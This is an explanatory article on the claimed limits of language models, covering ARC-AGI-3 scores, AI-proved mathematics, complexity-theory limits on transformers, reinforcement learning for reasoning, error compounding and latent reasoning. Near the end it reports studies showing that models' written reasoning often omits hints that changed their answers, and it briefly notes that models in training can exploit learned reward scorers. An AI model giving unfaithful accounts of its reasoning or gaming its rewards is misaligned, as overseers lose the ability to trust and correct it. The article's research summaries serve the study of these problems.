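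Two months later, ARC Prize saw the same behavior without Schema. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. ARC Prize had expected models to absorb useful ideas from harnesses, as they did with chain of thought. If that keeps happening, today's models' need for an outside procedure is weak evidence that the next ones will need it too.

ARC Prize had also predicted that people would keep needing fewer actions than AI, even after AI could finish the games. That limit fell too, as Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

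### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize said from the start that beating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system was AGI, and repeated this when Astra beat the benchmark. Unlike ordinary work, the games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal.

The later models may also have benefited from practice, because companies developed them after the format became public and could have trained them on similar games without seeing the private ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a small check on this using Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 only tied with Claude Fable 5 on Witness, despite clearly leading it on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but it did worse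 than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less usual way. This matters a great deal under Chollet's definition, which is meant to exclude skill that comes from practice with a genre. Still, Witness is one person's benchmark, and the check covered Opus 5, not Astra.

Broader tests also suggest that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure general intelligence itself. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and did worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. If ARC-AGI-3 did measure general intelligence, a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% under the standard harness should have come with gains on other tests.

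Some of the criticism of Astra's score is weaker. Live Science reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspect OpenAI of searching for favorable settings, and that a draft announcement gave a score of 98.6% while the final one gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's own results include both scores, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI may well have picked the best of six settings, but the worst still scored 96.7%.

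### Mathematics as a second case

Another common prediction was that a system trained to predict text could recombine known proofs but never settle a hard open question. In 2026 AI systems settled many such questions, including two of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from the standard estimate.

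Alpöge's summary ran to four pages and the computer-checkable version to more than 17 million lines, according to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*. A week later, Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported that several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, and that the statement it proved was the intended one. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports that Claude proved a 1979 conjecture of Leslie Valiant's that is central to the theory of how hard algebraic computations are. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with little human help, proved the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which says that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it.

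The strong form of the prediction has failed. The Russian academician Alexei Khokhlov, quoted by Nakanune.ru, makes the narrower claim that people posed all these problems and nobody has yet shown that AI can pose good ones itself. That fairly describes the published record. Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well, because a program can check every step of a formal proof. A developer can reward correct proofs in training, and a team of agents can easily discard thousands of failed attempts, but no program can check whether a question was worth asking. Even with the Riemann proof, other mathematicians had to start rebuilding the argument in ordinary mathematical language before their colleagues could use its ideas.

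### The limits that still show

The clearest remaining gap is between work that a program can check and work that takes a person's judgment. The Remote Labor Index measures the second kind with 240 real freelance jobs, each collected with the client's request, the necessary files and the product the client accepted. AI agents are given the same jobs. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met the required standard on 99 of the 240 jobs (41.25%). The same model led ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness.

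Each agent in the index starts with a finished brief and all the files, which makes the work easier in one respect than many real jobs, where the client isn't sure at first what they want. But agents are improving quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 completed only 21.25%, and the best agent completed 2.5% when the index first appeared in October 2025.

Some tasks fall in between, because experiments can check the answers. In November OpenAI and the company Onava asked an early version of GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that would stick to five targets linked to cancer and immune disorders. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 worked, including at least one for each target. An 11% success rate is useful when tests are quick and failures are harmless, but not when a task allows only one attempt or nobody can tell which attempt succeeded.

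Length is a separate difficulty. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures it with a time horizon: the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's first such study, in March 2025, the best model's horizon was about an hour. For success four times out of five, it was only about 15 minutes. Newer models have left the one-hour mark far behind, but the distance between "usually" and "reliably" has a simple cause. If an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any moment, its chance of success on a task of length t is

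p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the time horizon. With a horizon of 10 hours, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 3.2 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better than this.

OpenAI's own September figures also show Astra doing better on mathematics than on long tasks. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which consists of long system administration and programming tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where an agent has to complete a business process across several applications. Percentages from different tests aren't strictly comparable. But a program can check the results of all three tests, so a lack of checking can't fully explain the weakness on long tasks.

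### What makes a claimed limit testable

Chollet's program has produced better evidence than most criticism of language models because ARC Prize committed itself in advance. It kept tasks private, tried them on untrained people, published a scoring formula and then reported that its own forecast about action efficiency had been wrong. Its weakness was in specifying the test conditions. The claim that "language models can't do this" is too vague unless it specifies what the model may remember, which tools it may use, how much it may spend and whether it may practice on similar tasks. In the same month, GPT-6 Astra solved ARC-AGI-3 or fell well short of solving it depending on what it was allowed to remember.

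The claim also needs to specify a kind of system. "No language model will manage it without long reasoning", "no transformer will manage it" and "no frozen model will manage it" are different predictions, and the same result can refute one without refuting the others. The ARC record supports the first for several years, contradicts the second for these puzzles, and is ambiguous on the third because some contest entries adapt themselves to each puzzle while they work on it.

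ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test invention, with tasks that require a new idea and not just the application of a known one. It will be the hardest version to score. A proof checker can verify an answer, and counting actions can show how quickly a player learned a game, but scoring invention also requires establishing that the idea was not already in the trillions of tokens of training text.

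## Are there problems that a transformer cannot compute?

Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, can sometimes prove that a transformer would fail at a task however well it was trained, whereas a benchmark can show only that today's models fail. Some of its theorems hold for every possible setting of a transformer's weights, and these are the most rigorous basis for calling the transformer a dead end.

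### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

Each layer of a transformer updates every position at the same time, using only the previous layer's output. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, those steps must happen in successive layers. A model with 80 layers has 80 rounds of attention before it emits a token, whether the prompt contains ten tokens or a million. An LSTM, by contrast, updates its memory after every token, so a million tokens give it a million sequential steps.

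Five cups stand in a row with a different ball under each. If someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, the ball that began in position 1 ends in position 5. If the same swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends in position 3. The result therefore depends on the order of the swaps as well as how often each occurred. A person can solve the puzzle by remembering the current arrangement, one of 120 possibilities, and updating it after each swap. Mathematicians call the set of all rearrangements of five objects S5, and working out the combined effect of a long series of them is the S5 word problem.

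A solver can go faster than one swap at a time by combining neighboring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, doing all the combinations in each round at once. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the series, so a fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough series.

Some problems have a shortcut that takes the same number of rounds however long the input is. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of a light switch. You can tell whether the light is on by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd or even, but nobody has found such a shortcut for five cups.

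### The class TC0

Complexity theorists study shortcuts of this kind with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, however long the input is. The gates in each layer work in parallel, so the number of steps is also fixed. The total number of gates may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, the circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a given number of their inputs are 1.

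Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a log-precision transformer can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers in a single pass. "Log precision" means the number of bits in each internal value grows with the logarithm of the input length. This is enough to record a position in the text, which takes about 20 bits for a million tokens. The proof replaces each part of the network with gates. Attention consists mostly of adding many numbers, which threshold gates can do in a fixed number of rounds, so a fixed number of transformer layers becomes a circuit of fixed depth.

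*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such results, notes that a transformer with the same number of bits of precision at every input length falls into a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits can't tell whether most of their inputs are 1. Unlimited precision would make transformers much more powerful, but no real computer has it.

The case for placing the five cups outside TC0 rests on David Barrington's 1989 proof that the S5 word problem is among the hardest in a class called NC1. The depth of NC1 circuits may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, as it does in the pairing method. If TC0 circuits could track five cups, they could solve every other problem in NC1, including the evaluation of any logical formula. Most complexity theorists think that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that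 TC0 is smaller than P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length). Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed that question as open in August 2026. The claim that a transformer can't track five cups in one pass therefore depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1. TC0 circuits can track four cups, because rearrangements of four objects break down into simpler operations that threshold gates can handle by counting.

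Some more useful problems also contain the cup problem. Merrill and colleagues set up a chessboard with a rook and four queens side by side and found a sequence of 12 legal moves that swaps two of them. A model that could follow any list of moves, each written as a starting square and a target square, could therefore solve the S5 problem. So could a model that could follow every Python program that swaps variables, or every story in which five people trade coins.

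### What written steps add

The theorem stops applying once a model reads back its own output. A transformer can track the cups by writing down the arrangement after every swap, because each new line then depends only on the line before and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such notes help, depending on how many intermediate tokens the model may write for an input of n tokens:

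| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with a working memory of about log n bits |
| About n | All regular languages, including the five cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. The cups need no more than 120 states. Intermediate tokens hardly help if their number grows only logarithmically with the input length, to about ten for a thousand-token input. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter bound, under which a model with logarithmically many tokens stays within TC0.

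In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each new token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, so the text takes the place of the tape. To read the current cell, the transformer uses attention to add up the past moves, which gives the machine's position, and then to retrieve the symbol the machine wrote the last time it was there.

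This construction needs four assumptions. The network has log precision, with the intermediate tokens now counted in the length. Its attention is "saturated", meaning it divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and gives the rest none. Each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself. Finally, the network can normalize a chosen part of a vector, whereas a standard transformer normalizes the whole vector. The upper limits in the table hold without the last three assumptions. The claim that about n intermediate tokens give more power than none also depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1.

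A newer theorem does not depend on that conjecture. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that once a model may write at least about n tokens, a slightly larger allowance, such as n^1.01 instead of n, always lets it solve additional problems. In principle, then, a longer chain of thought never stops being useful. In practice, the number of tokens is a serious limit, since "a fixed power of n" could mean n³, which is a billion tokens for a thousand-token question.

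### Why Mamba has the same limit, and how to lift it

A model with a running memory looks like the obvious cure. Mamba, a 2023 design that its developers offered as an alternative to attention, updates a fixed-size memory h at each token:

h_i = A_i h_(i−1) + B_i x_i

Here x_i is the vector for the current token, the matrix A_i determines what happens to the old memory, and B_i determines what to add. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba and its predecessor S4 nevertheless stay within TC0. Mamba's A_i is diagonal, so it rescales each number in the memory separately. The product of many diagonal matrices is the same in any order, and a shallow circuit can compute it. The cup problem is hard because its result depends on the order of the steps.

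Two changes lift the limit. One is to apply a nonlinear function after every update, as older recurrent networks such as the LSTM do, but then it is hard to train on all positions in parallel. The other is to let each token choose a matrix that mixes the entries of the memory. DeltaNet, a related design, uses

A = I − β k kᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number that the network chooses for each token. Suppose the first two entries of the memory stand for the balls under cups 1 and 2, and k is (1, −1)/√2 in those entries. With β = 2, the matrix swaps the two entries exactly. With β = 1, it replaces both by their average, which erases the information about which ball was where. Early versions of DeltaNet kept β between 0 and 1. As *DeltaProduct* (2025) recounts, doubling that range lets a single layer track any series of swaps. The update remains linear,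 so developers can still train on the whole sequence in parallel, according to *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026).

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) points out that layers with a fixed-size memory do worse than attention when a task requires recalling many details from the text.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. Since developers need parallel training to build very large models, this would be a weakness of scaling itself. DeltaNet suggests that avoiding these limits takes fairly few rounds of computation. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the input's length and is about 20 for a million tokens.

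### From the theorems to a "dead end"

The theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. The pairing method needs only 16 rounds for 64,000 swaps, so if a round takes a few layers, a transformer with a hundred layers has enough depth in principle. The theorems also rule out only a model that is right about every possible series of swaps, so a model that is right about 99% of the programs people write would not contradict them. And a model that can run code doesn't have to track the cups itself, because a few lines of Python will do it.

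The results can also depend on numerical precision. According to an earlier theorem, which assumed exact arithmetic, DeltaNet with the narrow range of β could never tell an odd count from an even one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a counterexample that relies on rounding. When numbers are rounded to two decimals, a suitable update makes the memory alternate forever between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16), which is enough to keep track of odd and even.

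For these reasons, the TC0 results don't show that transformers are a dead end. They do show that a transformer needs a way to work in stages on certain problems, but every reasoning model has one. The positive theorems are also limited, because they prove that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them.

### What trained models learn

In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a puzzle almost identical to the cup puzzle, in which five people swap colored balls. The training examples had 2 to 10 swaps, and the tests had more. They compared ordinary transformers with looped ones, which run the same layers repeatedly, here once per swap. An answer counted only if all five balls were right, which random guessing achieves less than 1% of the time.

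| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7 layers | 28.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary, 12 layers | 38.1% | 0% |
| Looped, 1 layer | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Looped, 4 layers | 99.4% | 35.1% |

The 7-layer transformer and the one-layer looped model both scored 100% on new puzzles with 2 to 10 swaps, so they had learned the task at those lengths. Even the best looped models were close to chance on puzzles with 40 to 80 swaps. TC0 doesn't explain why the 12-layer transformer did so badly on 11 to 19 swaps, since the pairing method needs at most five rounds for that many. The solution it learned worked up to 10 swaps and little further. The looped models were also fragile. The one-layer looped model dropped from 90.6% to 0.3% when Jung and colleagues spelled out each swap in several tokens, as an ordinary sentence would, and used a standard encoding of positions.

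Written steps don't automatically solve this problem. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained small models more than 200,000 times, mostly to add up a list of numbers and give the remainder after division. Without written steps, a six-layer transformer learned only the smallest cases. When it wrote out the running totals, it learned lists of up to 20 numbers, with remainders after division by 5, from about 1,700 examples. But on lists twice as long as those in training, it did no better than chance in any setting, with or without written steps. The 2023 theorem shows that suitable weights exist for any length, but training didn't find them.

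Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether the transformer had learned a single rule for all lengths. If a model learns a reusable rule, training it on all lengths together should take fewer examples than training a separate model for each length. For the transformer with written totals, joint training took about 3.6 times as many examples as the separate models combined, so what it learned at one length interfered with learning the others. LSTMs that gave the total after each number usually stayed almost perfectly accurate at twice the training length. They failed when they had to read the whole list before writing the totals, probably because their memory couldn't hold the list.

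These were tiny networks that had seen only one task, and a model with broad pretraining might learn a more general procedure. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* introduces StateBench, a benchmark that can test larger models on long lists of assignments to variables. It has four levels of difficulty: setting a variable once (x = 4), overwriting it with a new value, changing it by an amount (x = x + 5), and copying or swapping variables (x = y). Among models of 275 million parameters trained on up to 256 assignments, the transformers did not fully learn the swaps even at those lengths. Gated DeltaNet with the wider range of β learned them and kept working up to about ten times that length.

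But the right architecture was not enough. A 7-billion-parameter hybrid of attention and such DeltaNet layers, pretrained on ordinary text and code, did no better than chance on the swaps at any length. Its pretraining had not taught it the skill that the small model learned by training on them.

Four recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well when the assignments only set or overwrote values. On the two harder levels, they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. More likely than not being able to compute the answer, the models don't keep an accurate record over thousands of updates, which depends on their training and on how many tokens they may use. The TC0 limit is again a poor explanation, because updates such as x = x + 5 lie within TC0 when the values have a fixed maximum, as they do in the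 benchmark, and reasoning models can write out intermediate steps.

This weakness could matter for real software. The researchers examined CruxEval, a set of short Python functions, and found that in a large group of them, changing a variable at nearly any step could alter the final result. A model that only reads such code has to get nearly every step right, while an agent can run the code to get the result.

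## Does reasoning in steps take language models past their limits?

Theorems show that a transformer can in principle solve harder problems by writing out intermediate steps, but they don't show that real models benefit. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models did. When they put eight worked examples with the reasoning spelled out before each question, the share of grade-school word problems that Google's PaLM model got right rose from 18% to 57%, with no change to the model's weights. A few months later, other researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question also helped.

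### From prompts to rewards

Prompting can only bring out reasoning the model already picked up from its training text. Developers could add more worked solutions to that text, but good ones are scarce and expensive. RL avoids this problem because the model writes its own reasoning and a program checks only the final answer. OpenAI trained o1 this way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method when it released R1 in January 2025. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RL with checkable rewards the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining.

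The alternative is a learned reward, in which a second network, trained on human preferences, scores each answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends a checking program instead wherever a task's results can be checked. The program always gives the same answer the same score and takes almost no compute to run, whereas a model in training can find answers that a learned scorer wrongly rates highly.

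### One training step

The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. The model writes four separate answers, each with its own chain of thought, and the program gives 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread:

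advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 308 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make every token in the right answer more likely in its context and every token in the three wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A cap keeps each step small. With a common setting of the cap, if a token in the right answer had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 doesn't improve the training objective any further. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

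In this procedure, all tokens in an answer share the same advantage, so a pointless or mistaken step gets credit if the final answer is right. If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. As a result, *POPE* (2026) describes, the model keeps improving on easy problems while training on the hard ones stalls, however long it runs.

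Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this benefit in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as more words came in. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek's V3 failed at even four additions. With it, R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

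### Does RL teach anything new?

The gains could mean that RL teaches a model new ways to reason, or that it makes the model more reliable at reasoning it could already do. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If RL only improves reliability, the model from before RL should catch up with the trained one when both get enough attempts.

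In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further with reinforcement learning (RL), on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The RL-trained versions solved more problems on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

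A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, especially with hundreds of tries, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The original model had produced at least one sound chain of thought for five out of six of the hardest problems it could solve from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The RL-trained model had done so for four out of six. They concluded that current RL concentrates a model's probability on solutions it could already find and makes the rarer ones less likely. Training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of tries.

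RL is still useful when someone needs one good answer and can't pick it out of 256, as when asking a model for medical advice. A proof checker can pick out the right answer, so the loss of variety is a real drawback there. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses this by rewarding the best answer in a group instead of the average one, which keeps the answers more varied and lets the model solve more problems.

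Later studies found that RL can also teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built puzzles around a made-up programming language, so the solutions could not have been in the training text. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, so its average success rate was probably below 0.02%. Ordinary GRPO taught it nothing, as expected from the arithmetic. The team then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. After about 100 training steps, the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program, but it succeeded just often enough for ordinary rewards to work. Its success rate stayed under 1% for another 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the finished model solved the whole set.

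That is strong evidence against the idea that RL can never add an ability. But people supplied the partial credit, which few tasks outside programming offer so easily, and the new skills carried over unevenly. In a second family of tasks about simulating bouncing balls, trained models handled harder cases and combinations of skills they had practiced separately, but mostly failed when a problem called for a different kind of solution.

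Another remedy is to train the model first on solutions from a stronger model, the teacher. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each problem 256 times to find the problems just within and just beyond its reach. They trained it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of these, applied GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five starting models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. The new ideas came from the teacher, so this result partly agrees with Yue and colleagues.

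In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to translate informal descriptions of what a program should do into formal specifications. Within 256 attempts, the RL-trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model could not, and failed on only one that the starting model solved. So the pattern Yue and colleagues found is common but not universal. It seems to depend on whether the starting model already solves most of the problems and whether the rest provide any training signal.

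RL may need to change only a small share of a model's token choices to improve its reasoning, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Their RL-trained model solved 19.3% of 120 AIME problems on a single attempt, against 10.0% for the original model. They then had the original model write the answers, substituting the RL-trained model's token only where the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain.

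RL taught the model more than a style. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later replacements, so the choice of where to change course mattered. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model, because it kept more of the original model's variety. Most of the knowledge was already in the original model, and RL added a small number of decisions about how to use it.

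### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Apple researchers published the best-known argument that reasoning models don't really reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that could be made steadily harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with limits on who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

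The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better with fewer tokens. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made no difference.

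*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, objected that Apple had marked models as failing puzzles that have no solution. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Lawsen also argued that models failed Tower of Hanoi because they cut long lists of moves short, not because they misunderstood the puzzle. When he asked for a program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

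The objection that some puzzles were impossible is decisive for those puzzles, but Claude also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, the limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks, but the models collapsed at around 8, which takes about 2,550 tokens.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and the model still failed at around 8 disks. On River Crossing puzzles that had solutions, it solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work, so the number of moves was a poor measure of difficulty. Apple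 had found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures. But the same models could write the procedure correctly as a program, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had no general solution.

### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun has a more general argument against models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing can bring it back, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still right is

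(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, 37% of answers are correct. At 1,000 tokens, about 1 in 23,000 is. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" on that basis in September 2025.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether it describes real models. Miranda (2026) writes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it requires the error rate to be the same at every token, errors to be independent, and no error to be repairable. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

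Suppose instead that after a mistake, the model has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and fixing it. Its chance of being on course then settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%.

| Steps | On course, no repair | On course, 20% chance of repair per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

The 20% repair rate is only an illustration, but any fixed rate above zero keeps the probability of being correct from falling toward zero. This assumes that only the final state has to be right, which suits a calculation that the model can revise. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file or sends money to the wrong account, it may notice the mistake but be unable to undo it. LeCun's formula applies to such irreversible actions, though there are usually far fewer of them than tokens.

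Experiments show that models without reasoning can do even worse than the formula predicts. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, they gave models invented histories of their earlier answers, with different numbers of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the more the model made, probably because pretraining rewards it for continuing a text in the same manner. Larger models had the same problem, but earlier mistakes did not raise the error rate of reasoning models.

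Even if a model can't correct its mistakes, a small gain in accuracy per step lets it finish much longer tasks. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. Average scores on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing fast.

Voting is another way to repair errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. Each call gave the model only the current arrangement, the last move and a general strategy, and the model returned one move and the new arrangement. For each move, the system sampled replies until one led every other by three votes, discarding any that were too long or in the wrong format.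 It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

If a single reply is right with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance of getting through s steps is at least about

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives a 34% chance of completing a million steps without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting works if the right move is the most common reply and the errors are mostly independent. Someone also has to know how to divide the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in the prompt, so they solved the problem of carrying out a long plan but didn't address how to find one.

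### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

Reasoning models write text that looks like an account of how they reached their answers, and GRPO doesn't test whether that account is accurate. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) evaluates this kind of text in two ways. The first test cuts the chain of thought short at different points to see whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the missing text wasn't needed. The second gives the reasoning to another model to see whether it points clearly to one answer. The paper concludes that rewarding right answers isn't enough to ensure that the reasoning passes either test.

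In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the same thing by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence that the reasoning doesn't help the model reach its answer. On an easy question, the network can often find the answer before it writes anything, so the text may contribute little. But on the running-total task, V3 could not complete four additions without writing out steps, while R1 completed 100 by writing them out. A written step can also help the model compute an answer even if it isn't an honest or complete explanation of the computation.

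### Reasoning without words

If words only carry a model's reasoning from one step to the next, the model might reason better without them. When an ordinary model picks a token, most of the information in its final vector doesn't reach the next step's input. In latent reasoning, the model works on its internal vectors before it writes anything.

Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta presented in December 2024, feeds the last vector directly back in as the next input. They started from a model trained on written steps and gradually replaced those steps with vectors. On a logic test that required a search through many possible links, a version of GPT-2 scored 97% with Coconut and 77.5% with written steps. One vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a model that writes its steps out has to choose one. On grade-school mathematics, however, Coconut scored 34%,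 compared with 43% for written steps. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, whose results on reasoning tests improved as it repeated its layers more times.

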